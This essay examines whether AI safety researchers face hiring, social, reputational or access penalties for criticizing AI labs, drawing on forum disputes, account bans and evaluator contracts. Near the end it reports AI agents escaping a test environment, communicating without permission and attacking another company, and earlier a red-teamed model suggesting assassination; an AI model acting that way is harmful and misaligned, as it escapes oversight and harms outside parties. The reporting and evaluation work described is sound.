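Informal recommendations make this harder to trace. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, says he thinks it is very hard to get ahead in AI safety without a substantial piece of research, technical skill and references from people whom employers trust. A referee who felt that a candidate's criticism was unfair to his friends at Anthropic could describe her as talented but a little difficult. She could then lose the job because of her criticism, even if nobody at the company knew about it.

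Statistics wouldn't easily reveal the penalty either. Suppose researchers compared applicants who had criticized a lab with equally qualified applicants who hadn't, and 30% of the quiet ones received offers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given fall at the usual standard of statistical significance, they would need about this many people in each group:

- 60 for a fall of 20 points
- 1,250 for a fall of 5 points
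- 33,000 for a fall of 1 point

A five-point penalty is large enough to silence the researcher in the example, but a study of all 631 people who have been through MATS would be too small to detect it, even if they had all applied to the same lab. A study could therefore show whether labs routinely blacklist their critics, but probably not whether they are slightly less willing to hire them.

The existing data don't record why people didn't apply or were turned down. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which reports on a survey from 2024, found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. The remaining 46% could include people who were happy where they were; people who failed the first interview, possibly because a lab held something against them; and people who didn't apply because they assumed a lab would.

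A withdrawn offer would be easier to detect than a refusal. The candidate would have one letter offering her the job and another withdrawing it, and could point to what she had published in between. The lack of any known case is therefore slightly more reassuring about withdrawn offers than about refusals, but it is still little evidence of how labs treat critics who never get an offer.

Labs are also short of good people, which gives them a practical reason not to be vindictive. Kidd said around the start of 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. Hiring managers in the field tell him that they have the money and the need to hire but find it extremely hard, because too few applicants are good enough. A manager who rejects an excellent researcher over a blog post mostly hurts his own team. But when two candidates are borderline, he loses very little by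 picking the one who hasn't criticized the lab. If this is right, criticism is riskiest for junior researchers with unremarkable records.

### Critics whom labs hired

The best-known critic to get a job at a lab is probably Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic later that month. Kidd describes him as a co-leader of alignment science there.

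Leike's move shows that a lab will hire someone who has just publicly criticized another lab, but not whether OpenAI would have taken him back. His complaint also suited Anthropic, whose founders had all worked at OpenAI and which presents itself as the more careful company. Few outside researchers can expect a lab to treat them as it would a rival's head of safety.

Criticizing one lab could even improve a researcher's job prospects. In the earlier example, five labs would each hire her with a probability of 20%, so her chance of at least one offer is about 67% if she says nothing. If her criticism rules out the lab she criticized but raises the probability at each of the other four to 25%, her chance of at least one offer rises to about 68%. Nobody knows whether rivals react this way, but a small increase in their interest would be enough to cancel out the loss. A researcher who criticized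 all five labs, or who only wanted to work for the one she criticized, would get no such benefit.

Carlsmith is a better test because he criticized the company he was joining. In a post published after he left Open Philanthropy and before he started at Anthropic, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic try. His move to Anthropic angered some of the labs' critics, but the company doesn't seem to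 have held the post against him. According to Forethought, a research organization, he works on the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude and still writes independently.

He had also spent years writing about the same dangers before Anthropic hired him. At Open Philanthropy he wrote reports on AI systems that might seek power or pretend to share their developers' aims. Anyone at Anthropic who looked him up would have known roughly what he thought.

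Still, Anthropic could tolerate Carlsmith's criticism. Most of it applied to every company building advanced AI. He preferred Anthropic to its competitors and thought it was probably good for the world on balance. He commented on particular controversies, including the company's secret non-disparagement agreements and its changes to its safety policy, but in a footnote of what he called quick takes. He had already accepted the job by then, and he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Withdrawing the offer then would have embarrassed the company far more than the post did.

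Carlsmith also negotiated terms for his future writing. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but can otherwise publish what he likes, including about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write. He acknowledged that social pressure could still restrict him, and said that no longer being able to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. These terms are generous by the standards of most companies, but they may reflect how much Anthropic wanted him. A 24-year-old with one published paper would probably not think to ask for such terms.

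Other employees express similar views without apparent harm. In a discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*, someone who works on improving Anthropic's models called the world's approach to AI development "incredibly reckless" and said that a moratorium of several decades would be a substantial improvement. They also thought that people at labs tended not to be blunt enough about this. According to a commenter on Carlsmith's post, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Carlsmith hadn't signed, which he attributed to doubts about requiring public support.

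These cases strongly suggest that publicly saying AI could kill everyone doesn't rule out a job at a lab. At Anthropic, that view looks closer to an ordinary opinion. But none of the cases involves someone who accused a lab of a specific wrong, such as breaking a promise or misreporting a test result, and then got a job there. The student at the start of this section was considering publishing that kind of criticism. It is more awkward for a company than a warning about extinction, because the company can't reply that its competitors are just as bad.

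People who think a lab lies about its test results don't usually want to work there, so this gap in hiring could exist even if labs are perfectly tolerant of criticism.

### Turning the labs down

Some researchers avoid the problem by deciding that they don't want a job at a lab. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, published on the legal website Lawfare in September, Chandar and Frazier (2026) write that friends and colleagues have left prestigious universities, including their own, Stanford and the University of Texas. They describe AI expertise as increasingly concentrated in a "Silicon Tower" and warn that as the labs draw professors and students away from universities, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what those labs build.

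Academics who study AI from outside the labs give up early access to new models and the help those models provide, as well as a lab salary. Chandar and Frazier point out that lab employees work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. They cite OpenAI's claim that, for its median researcher, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labor.

This is a voluntary loss rather than a penalty, and it doesn't show that a lab would have objected to anything Chandar and Frazier wrote as employees.

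Others turn the labs down because they object to what the companies make. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to take a job at a leading AI lab, arguing that the labs' main product is research that brings dangerous AI closer. Someone who accepts this argument may hardly mind giving up the $550,000. Coxon went further and pledged to donate his equity after he resigned, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

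A researcher who has ruled out working at a lab no longer has to worry about what its hiring managers think of her, though she may still have friends who work there.

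## Friendships and reputation in the AI safety community

Friends and colleagues can penalize a researcher for criticizing a lab even if the lab never responds. Suppose she publishes a post accusing Anthropic of misreporting a test result, and a former coworker whose partner works there thinks the post was unfair. He may stop inviting her to dinner, choose another coauthor for his next paper, or give her a lukewarm reference. These are penalties for her criticism if he does them because of the post.

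His opinion matters because small organizations like to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he was choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than a stranger he had to vet. This is a sensible way to save time, but a researcher who falls out with a few well-connected people can lose opportunities she never hears about. Similarly, existing members of the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, have to trust a researcher before she can join, even if she works on alignment for a living.

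The damage also depends on how well a critic's contacts know one another. Suppose ten people might recommend her for jobs, and each has a 5% chance of turning against her over her post. If they decide independently, she has a 40% chance of losing at least one and almost no chance of losing them all. If they live together and discuss her, they may all come to the same view, and then she has something like a 5% chance of losing all ten. The average loss is half a person in both cases, but losing all ten could end her career in a small field, whereas losing one is a nuisance. If they are also her friends, she loses those friendships too.

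Kris Gulati and Lorenzo Palladini measured a similar effect among scholars whose statements had caused controversy. According to their abstract, quoted in *Academic Survivors and Thrivers After Cancelation Attacks*, citations to the scholars' earlier work fell by 4% after the controversy, and closely connected colleagues accounted for a disproportionate share of the fall. The earlier papers hadn't changed, so other academics seem to have avoided citing the scholars because of the controversy. The scholars also published 20% fewer papers than they otherwise would have, but that is harder to attribute to their peers, since people in a public dispute may write less.

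A 4% fall is small enough that someone with 500 citations a year would lose 20 and might not notice. The study is also not about AI, and a public controversy is usually worse than an unpopular blog post. Still, it suggests that close colleagues may be the first to back away, which would be harder on people whose close colleagues are also their friends and housemates.

### The Bay Area and London

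Work and private life overlap heavily in the Bay Area's AI safety community. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, including Berkeley and San Francisco. Some people in effective altruism and the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, only live with, date and talk online to others in those circles.

Some well-known people in AI safety are closely connected through work and family. Paul Christiano used to work at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He later became head of safety at the US government body that tests AI models, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario, now its chief executive. Karnofsky was living with the Amodeis when he advised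 on Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, where Dario worked at the time.

There are innocent reasons for these ties. For about a decade, hardly anyone took AI safety seriously, so the people who did naturally got to know each other. Academics also often marry other academics. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled the resulting tensions in good faith. Friendship can help a critic, who can ask a friend at a lab to check her facts before she publishes. But it also gives her more to lose, as it did for the man in "High Variance" who couldn't bring himself to question his friend's work.

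The evidence on London is much thinner. Transformer names the city alongside the Bay Area as a place where personal and professional relationships blur, but gives no examples of London couples or shared houses. What is public is mostly about jobs. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an article by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, lists several people at the UK AI Security Institute who came from labs:

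- Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team.
- Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The institute also describes its work with Google DeepMind as a partnership, and according to the article, an employee of the evaluator Apollo Research left for Google DeepMind. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, has housed both Apollo and training programs for new researchers. London therefore has everything needed for the same social pressures: a leading lab, a government tester, an evaluator and a supply of ambitious newcomers.

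It is unclear whether those pressures are as strong in London. Nobody seems to have published a London equivalent of *The Seeker's Game*, the collection of anonymous stories from Berkeley, perhaps because researchers in London live more separate lives or because writers have paid them less attention. The government pays the institute's staff, so they depend less on a small group of private donors than researchers at a Berkeley nonprofit do, which could make a London critic more secure.

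### Whether a former housemate can judge fairly

The ControlAI adviser's article started an argument on LessWrong about what these ties prove. The adviser thinks an evaluator should have a different culture from the labs, few friends at them and no prospect of a career there. Otherwise, in the adviser's view, auditors will feel they have to make their assessments look reasonable to their friends at AI companies. Among other examples, the adviser mentioned that the US institute's head of safety had worked at OpenAI and been housemates with Anthropic's chief executive.

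Some readers thought this was unfair. One commenter had lived with people he disagreed with and would happily disagree with them in public. He wanted critics to judge evaluators by what they had done, and pointed out that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because expertise is rare. Another objected that the two men had shared a house as long as nine years earlier. If the author believed Christiano was too friendly toward Anthropic to do his job, this commenter argued, the article should have given evidence from Christiano's work instead of relying on innuendo.

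The author replied that evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely, and that outsiders have to use whatever signs they can see because people hide misconduct and documenting it takes time. In the author's view, Karnofsky's later move to Anthropic was the kind of thing his old living arrangements predicted. Another commenter defended the author, saying that the whole scene shares one outlook and that, from inside, it can feel as if nothing else exists. This commenter wanted at least some evaluators with no connection to the scene.

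Both sides have a point, because accusing someone of bias takes much stronger evidence than declining to appoint them as an auditor. Suppose 10% of evaluators would soften a finding about a lab, and those who would are twice as likely as the rest to have lived with someone who now runs it. An evaluator who had such a housemate would then have about an 18% chance of softening a finding. It would be wrong to accuse her of bias on that basis, since she is probably fair. But someone choosing between her and an equally good evaluator with no ties could reasonably choose the other one.

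These figures are invented, and Karnofsky's career is weak evidence for the real ones because he was chosen as an example after he had moved. A proper test would also count lab founders' housemates who never went to work for them. Being married to a founder is also a far closer tie than having once been a founder's housemate.

The argument stayed friendly. LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, and the author upvoted the first objector's comments while marking disagreement. But this kind of criticism requires a critic to discuss other people's private lives, which can easily offend them. The author had left marriages out of the article to be polite.

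### Holly Elmore's break with effective altruism

Holly Elmore's case is the fullest public account of someone losing friends in this community over AI labs. She was a leading figure in effective altruism for a decade, organizing at Harvard and working at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. She has written that campaigning for a pause in AI development then forced her to quit her job and eventually give up a community she loved. She hasn't said that Rethink Priorities asked her to leave. In 2023 Open Philanthropy declined to support pause advocacy, for reasons she considered nonsensical and later attributed to its ties with Anthropic.

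Early in 2024, Elmore led a protest outside OpenAI. The company had changed its usage policy on military work, but Elmore wrote in her press release that it had changed its charter, the more fundamental document that sets out its mission. When she noticed the mistake, she spent hours correcting it wherever she could find it and told the protesters' group chat. Mikhail Samin, who had attended the protest, didn't think this was enough. He sent her a draft post that she read as an accusation of lying, and she spent part of what should have been a celebration crying in a bathroom.

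She told Samin that he could publish it. Samin's LessWrong profile lists a post that accuses an unnamed effective altruist of deceptive messaging and calls for mechanisms to prevent such plans. It had a score of 25 and one comment there. Samin was also critical of the labs, and his complaint was about her accuracy, not her decision to protest against OpenAI.

Elmore also accused effective altruists more broadly of lacking courage. She said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered going against AI companies or losing the legitimacy of being associated with them. A former OpenAI employee agreed, and described struggling with the same thing, especially while at the company. This person added that peer pressure, money and status affect people who think they are immune. Others replied that most effective altruists weren't trying to speed up AI and that she was blaming a whole community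 for what a minority did. When one of them explained his doubts about an early pause, she said all she heard was excuses.

The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators later reprimanded her. She says they did so because she was upset that many of the forum's members were part of the problem, and that the forum featured one of her posts the same week. She concluded that she couldn't make her case there if it made people feel bad, and she mostly stopped commenting.

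In a farewell post, she said she would stop using the account, write off people who were friendly with labs, and stop going to parties where she had to be nice to lab employees. "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends," she wrote, although lab employees could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving.

The replies were more sympathetic than the post would lead one to expect. One reader had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier writing, and asked her not to write off people like him. Another disagreed with her at the time but thought she might turn out to be right. This reader also believed social conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons more people didn't openly oppose working at labs.

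She did return near the end of 2025 to explain why PauseAI US, the group she runs, hadn't taken part in that year's donation election, in which forum users vote on how to divide a pot of money. The main reason was that her father was dying, but she also no longer thought effective altruists were worth trying to persuade. She described them as something like an extended family that had made her choose between them and doing the right thing.

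This time the discussion went worse. One commenter warned that her tone was driving away people who might support her, and she took this as a threat to stop caring about the problem. She told a man she was arguing with, "PauseAI doesn't need you." Another commenter pointed out that he had already worked with a member of her team on a project promoting grassroots outreach to Congress.

The losses in this story have different causes:

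| What happened | Who decided it | Was it a penalty for criticizing labs? |
|---|---|---|
| She left Rethink Priorities | Elmore, who says the campaign forced her to | Unclear |
| Open Philanthropy declined to support pause advocacy | The funder | Possibly, but it may have doubted that the campaign would work |
| Samin accused her of deceptive messaging | Samin | Probably not, since he objected to an error |
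| Forum moderators reprimanded her | The moderators | Probably not, since by her account the issue was how she talked about other members |
| She stopped being friends with lab employees | Elmore | No, this was a chosen cost |

The table oversimplifies Elmore's break with the community. A person can end a friendship that the other side has already neglected, and her writing suggests she felt abandoned long before she left. But in the posts explaining the break, she doesn't describe a particular friend who dropped her for attacking a lab. Her most concrete example is of effective altruists who wouldn't come to her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the strategy. She could reasonably feel betrayed by that, but declining to join a protest is not a penalty.

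Forum users also weren't uniformly hostile to her. One commenter reviewed her posts about AI from the previous two years and found that they had generally scored well. Two comments in which she complained that effective altruists were too close to AI companies scored 51 and 39. A much sharper post, in which she told readers they were deluded and selling out, scored only 3, but from 60 votes, so many people must have supported it as well as opposed it. PauseAI US had come close to winning prize money in the previous donation election, and some people who followed the discussion donated to it directly.

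Elmore's support for a pause is not unusual on the forum. Another commenter cited a poll of its users in which 13% said nobody should ever build human-level AI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately and 21% wanted one if a particular threshold was reached. In total, 60% favored stopping AI at some point, while 5% wanted to accelerate it. If those figures are representative, Elmore probably got into trouble less for wanting a pause than for telling people that their friends and careers were shameful.

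Elmore thinks ordinary forum users like the idea of a pause, as most of the public does when someone explains it, and that her quarrel is with the Bay Area insiders who work at labs or control grants. She could be right, because a poll of readers around the world is little evidence of how people behave at parties in Berkeley.

### Critics who stayed anonymous

Some critics have hidden their names to avoid professional harm. In 2023 two people using the name Omega published long critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years of experience, and the other was a community member who didn't do technical work. They said they would have liked to sign their names but didn't think it would be wise professionally.

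Omega's anonymity is good evidence that Omega expected to be harmed for criticizing openly. Readers can't check an anonymous critic's motives or experience, and the critic gets no credit for careful work. Omega accepted these disadvantages, so the worry was probably sincere.

The anonymity of Omega's two authors doesn't show that they feared an AI lab. Redwood is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, Conjecture is a startup in London, and neither was a leading developer of AI models. The series covered safety organizations with more than $10 million a year in funding, and it left out OpenAI on the grounds that others had already criticized it. The people who could have hurt Omega would have been other safety researchers, their funders and their friends, so criticizing a nearby nonprofit may have been riskier for the two authors than criticizing a lab.

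### Signed attacks on Anthropic

Remmelt Ellen and Mikhail Samin both criticized Anthropic under their own names in 2025. Ellen argued that the company's founders had sped up AI development by building ever larger models at OpenAI and then competing with it. He wanted the AI safety community to stop judging Anthropic by its reputation for caution. He warned readers that his post wasn't balanced, and admitted that leaving out the good things Anthropic's staff had done felt unfair.

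The post had a respectable score of 79 on the Effective Altruism Forum and four comments. One reader suggested a way to strengthen the argument, Ellen replied twice to thank him and add it, and the fourth comment was an automated summary. Nobody defended Anthropic. Readers may have agreed, been uninterested, or not wanted to argue in public about a company where they had friends.

Samin's November 28 post on LessWrong got a much livelier response. In it, he accused Anthropic's leaders of misleading employees and investors, lobbying to weaken safety laws and quietly dropping commitments. One supporter called it among the most persuasive and important articles he had read on the site, and thought much of the skepticism came from embarrassment that the community had trusted first OpenAI and then Anthropic.

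Other commenters accepted part of the case. One thought that many people, including most of Anthropic's staff, trusted the company too much, but also that it was probably good that Anthropic had built more capable models. The same commenter thought it was a mistake to talk about trusting a company as if it were one person. An Anthropic employee on the alignment team wrote that he was very tired of these discussions. He said he had a lot of non-public information that pointed the other way, and that several of the post's claims came from people who he knew had lied about the company.

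In the reply most relevant to reputation, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that someone should collect the evidence in one place. But he thought Samin was trying more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand it, and said he had also found two of Samin's earlier critiques weak. After one of them, he had made a mental note that Samin tended to make careless accusations. Another commenter, who admitted to having only glanced at Samin's writing, thought Ngo had raised something important.

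A critic's reputation can suffer this way without anyone retaliating. Ngo remembered an earlier post, which affected how he read the next one, and his opinion influenced someone who had barely read either. Ngo helped readers if the earlier critiques were careless, but otherwise Samin lost credibility he deserved. Either way, Samin had to spend part of the discussion defending himself when he wanted to talk about Anthropic.

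Ngo also speculated that Samin's Russian background might make him quick to assume bad faith, and compared him with another Russian critic. Samin objected in private and in public, and Ngo edited the comment. This was unpleasant to deal with after publishing a piece about corporate governance, and it would discourage some people from writing another.

Ngo's disclosures show how personal and financial ties overlap in this community. About two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. He was friends with the founders of a biotechnology company that Samin had criticized for working with OpenAI, and with Oliver Habryka, whom Samin had also criticized. He had donated to Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. These ties don't make his criticism wrong, and he disclosed them without being asked, but a reader who didn't know about them might have taken him for a neutral party.

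Part of this dispute is about how careful a critic has to be. Ngo wanted Samin to make fewer claims, support each one solidly and explain what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. He acknowledged that this made criticism harder, because Samin now had the stress of justifying himself. In a separate argument on the same question, one LessWrong writer objected that people demand journalistic standards of anyone who might harm a reputation, but not of anyone who praises. He thought this made communities see their own members and allies as better than they are. His opponent believed that strict standards make criticism better rather than gentler, and that people take a community's complaints more seriously if it is known for getting things right.

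A strict standard of evidence probably prevents some false accusations, but also some true ones. If an accusation takes ten minutes to write and ten hours to document, some people with true accusations won't have time to document them. Critics outside the lab are at a particular disadvantage because most of the evidence is inside it. The Anthropic employee could say that private information contradicted Samin's account, and readers had no way to check.

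Neither Samin nor Ellen appears to have lost a job or a grant because of these posts. Samin was at little risk of losing a job, since he runs two small nonprofits, according to his Alignment Forum profile. He does depend on other people's goodwill, though, and he kept at least some of it. He published his criticism of Habryka just before a writing residency at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley, because he didn't want to use skills he learned from Lightcone against it. He still attended, and people there congratulated him on the Anthropic post, which he wrote during the residency.

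The post may also have let other people criticize Anthropic without giving their names. Samin thanked but didn't name those who had been willing to share information, and he offered to keep further contributions private. That suggests at least some of them preferred to let him take the risk. Unlike most of them, he was already known as a critic, so criticizing a lab again did less to change his reputation.

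### What votes leave out

A forum post can get a high score and still harm the critic who wrote it in ways the score doesn't show. Suppose 100 people vote on her post, 80 in favor and 20 against, with each vote counting for one point. The post scores 60 and looks popular. But if only five people are likely to offer her work, and all five are among the 20 who voted against it, the post has seriously harmed her career.

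Votes on these forums are also anonymous. A researcher at a nonprofit that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff can upvote an attack on the company without his colleagues finding out. Writing a supportive comment under his own name is riskier. When a post gets a high score and few comments, as Ellen's did, readers may have agreed with the critic but been nervous about saying so. They may also have agreed and had nothing to add, so the pattern is only weak evidence that they were nervous.

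A low score doesn't prove a penalty either. One of Elmore's supporters suspected that readers downvoted posts like hers because they wanted well-paid jobs at Anthropic. Some may have, but others presumably disliked being told they were deluded. Nobody can see who voted or why, so we can't tell the two groups apart.

### Hostility toward people at labs

People who work at labs, or defend them, can lose friends too. The clearest example is Elmore's farewell post, which ended her friendships with a whole group of people because of where they worked. She accused lab employees of betraying humanity. One of her supporters called it immoral for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, to advertise safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that people who took them were helping reckless companies look responsible. Some critics were similarly angry with Carlsmith when he joined Anthropic.

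Lab employees who join public arguments are often outnumbered, and they aren't free to say everything. In the discussion of Samin's post, the Anthropic employee could only allude to what he knew, and a commenter complained that this amounted to asking everyone to defer to his judgment. Someone from OpenAI wrote that he was glad Anthropic existed and that many attacks on both companies rested on naive views of the world. When readers pressed him on whether the companies were trustworthy, he apologized in advance for not replying much further, because blog comments weren't the right place for that argument.

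An outside researcher can face social consequences for criticizing or defending a lab, depending on who her friends are. It may be hard to say that Anthropic broke a promise in a house full of its employees, and just as hard to say that it kept one among people who campaign for a pause. Disagreeing with the employees may also hurt her job prospects, because they are more likely to know about openings.

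## Access to models, data and lab colleagues

A researcher who falls out with people at a lab can also lose what she needs for her work. She needs an account to test a chatbot, and may need free computing credits for a large study. She needs early access to models to study their dangers before release, and the company's own records to investigate an accident. She may also rely on lab employees to answer her questions or write papers with her.

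A lab can easily take away most of a critic's access. It can close her account, let her credits run out, leave her off the list of testers for its next model, or refuse to let its staff put their names on her paper. Unless she has a contract, the lab doesn't have to warn her first or hear an appeal.

### Banned accounts

Late in 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would make close copies of copyrighted work. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) reported that the company banned him and wiped his account when he spoke out about the problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, wrote that this happened the same day and called it retaliation.

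The ban meant that Southen lost access to the tool and to his image history, which for a researcher is also the record of the tests. He and Marcus still continued the experiments and wrote a long paper about them, and a journalist at Tom's Hardware replicated the main result.

Tim Boucher was asking Midjourney for pictures of a "dystopian resort" when he discovered that it would generate nudity despite its filters. The Debrief covered his findings on February 1, and Boucher told The Daily Dot that Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours later. Journalists at The Daily Dot then opened their own account and found that prompts as ordinary as "beach party photos" didn't trigger the filters.

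Boucher could appeal only by writing to Midjourney's one email address. He asked for a refund and for the images he had made for his books and art projects, which he owned under the company's policy. Subscriptions cost $10 to $120 a month, so the images were probably worth more to him than the refund.

The publicity almost certainly led to both bans, since the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If Midjourney closed 1% of its accounts each year at random, the chance of a particular account closing on a particular day would be about 1 in 36,500. Boucher wrote that the press coverage "presumably" caused his ban. But the publicity could have either embarrassed Midjourney or alerted it to someone breaking its rules, and a ban would clearly be a penalty for criticism only in the first case.

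To test whether a system will do something forbidden, a researcher usually has to ask it to. Midjourney later changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who uses the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. The rule doesn't distinguish a researcher who checks for copying from a customer who wants free pictures of film characters. DailyAI sympathized with the company and asked whether Southen would complain to Xerox if somebody photocopied his art. The comparison is a little unfair, because a photocopier only copies what its user puts on the glass, whereas Southen wanted to know what Midjourney would copy from its training material.

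Midjourney makes an image generator and isn't a leading developer of general-purpose AI, so these cases are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would treat someone who embarrassed them. They do show how quickly a company can cut off someone's access and how little that person can do about it.

### A promise not to punish testing

Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed a safe harbor for AI research in a 2024 paper. AI companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants to stop malicious users from claiming to be researchers, and someone who lost an account could appeal.

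The technical promise would matter more to someone like Southen, who lost his account but wasn't sued. An appeal would also produce better evidence, because the company would have to give its reason for the suspension. It would either name a rule or admit that it disliked the criticism. If it named a rule, outsiders could check whether it also enforced that rule against people who had praised it.

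However, a safe harbor that covers only vetted researchers would leave out some of the people who find embarrassing flaws. Southen was an artist and Boucher found his problem by accident, so neither had a university department to vouch for him beforehand. But a safe harbor for everybody would be easy to abuse, since anyone caught generating something illegal could claim to have been testing the filters.

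In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, clear rules for researchers, company programs that would accept reports about more than security bugs, and a shared center to pass reports on. The center would help because the same trick often works on several companies' models, and a researcher who tells only one lab leaves the others exposed. A standard route would also help researchers prove they had acted responsibly if a company later accused them of misuse.

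Labs have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, and in 2024 OpenAI extended its promise to some research on model safety. A researcher could still lose her account, though, and a promise about security research may not cover a test for political bias or copied film stills. Companies can also rewrite their terms, as Midjourney did, so she has to check the ones in force on the day of her test.

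None of these protections would give her a right to see a model before release. A lab chooses those testers itself.

### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 tests

In 2022 Nathan Labenz, who now hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, joined a group OpenAI had invited to red-team GPT-4, which means trying to make it behave badly before its public release. The first version he received would help with anything from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. According to the outline of the podcast's *From Poetry to Programming*, the model also suggested assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI later gave the testers a "safety edition," which he found hardly any safer, and the company couldn't give him details of its plans for controlling future models.

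Labenz discussed his worries with AI experts and leaders outside OpenAI. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board instead of going public, because its members cared about safety and would listen. One of them put him in touch with a board member, who had not tried GPT-4. Labenz urged the board member to try the model and look into the gap between what it could do and how well OpenAI could control it.

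OpenAI then removed him from the program. The Cognitive Revolution gives the reason as "conversations," which could mean his talk with the board member, his talks with outside experts, or both. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own account.

Almost any company would object to a tester discussing a secret product with outsiders. If OpenAI removed him for that, it was enforcing confidentiality, but if it removed him for telling a board member that the product was unsafe, it was punishing him for criticism. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would also have removed a tester who had praised GPT-4 to the same people, which would help show which reason applied.

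Labenz hadn't criticized OpenAI in public when he lost his access. He kept the story to himself until November 22, 2023, days after the board dismissed Sam Altman. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he wrote that he had waited a long time to share it, and he answered the title's question with "I don't think so." 80,000 Hours later retold the story on its podcast.

The removal doesn't seem to have done him lasting harm. Anyone could use GPT-4 from March 2023, so he lost a head start and the chance to influence the model before its release. He also gave OpenAI credit for taking safety more seriously afterward. The same removal could have ended a research project that depended entirely on seeing unreleased models.

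### What evaluators may publish

Third-party evaluators usually have written contracts, which protect them from some surprises but also restrict what they can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. They could use their results for research and teaching if they protected OpenAI's confidential information, which included any output from an unreleased model, and got the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results.

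Those are reasonable things to check, but the excerpts include no deadline for approval and no appeal process. An evaluator who found that an unreleased model lied to its users would need OpenAI's permission to show anyone those outputs. Once OpenAI released the model, the outputs would no longer be confidential on the ground that the model was unreleased, but the evaluator would still need approval to publish.

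METR got more freedom in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could remove their own non-public information. Until a company had approved the use of any of that information, it could also leave the project without anyone finding out, for example if it disliked how the assessment was going.

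In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

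OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Almost everything the investigators saw was non-public, so this gave OpenAI a great deal of control. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR also edited for tone and emphasis after hearing OpenAI's comments. Some readers thought that a report written on these terms shouldn't be called independent.

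Even so, METR could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions, and wrote that it hadn't, except where the report explicitly noted it. Apollo Research later negotiated more explicit protection for its work inside OpenAI, as Mowshowitz describes. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the lab can keep out | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
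| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Potentially anything, by withholding approval | Publish once OpenAI approves |
| METR's joint assessment, early 2026 | Its own non-public information | Publish without the companies' approval |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Any non-public information | Describe the terms and tell readers about important redactions |
| Apollo's assessment, November 2026 | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

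Transluce, another of the four evaluators that OpenAI chose in November, can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

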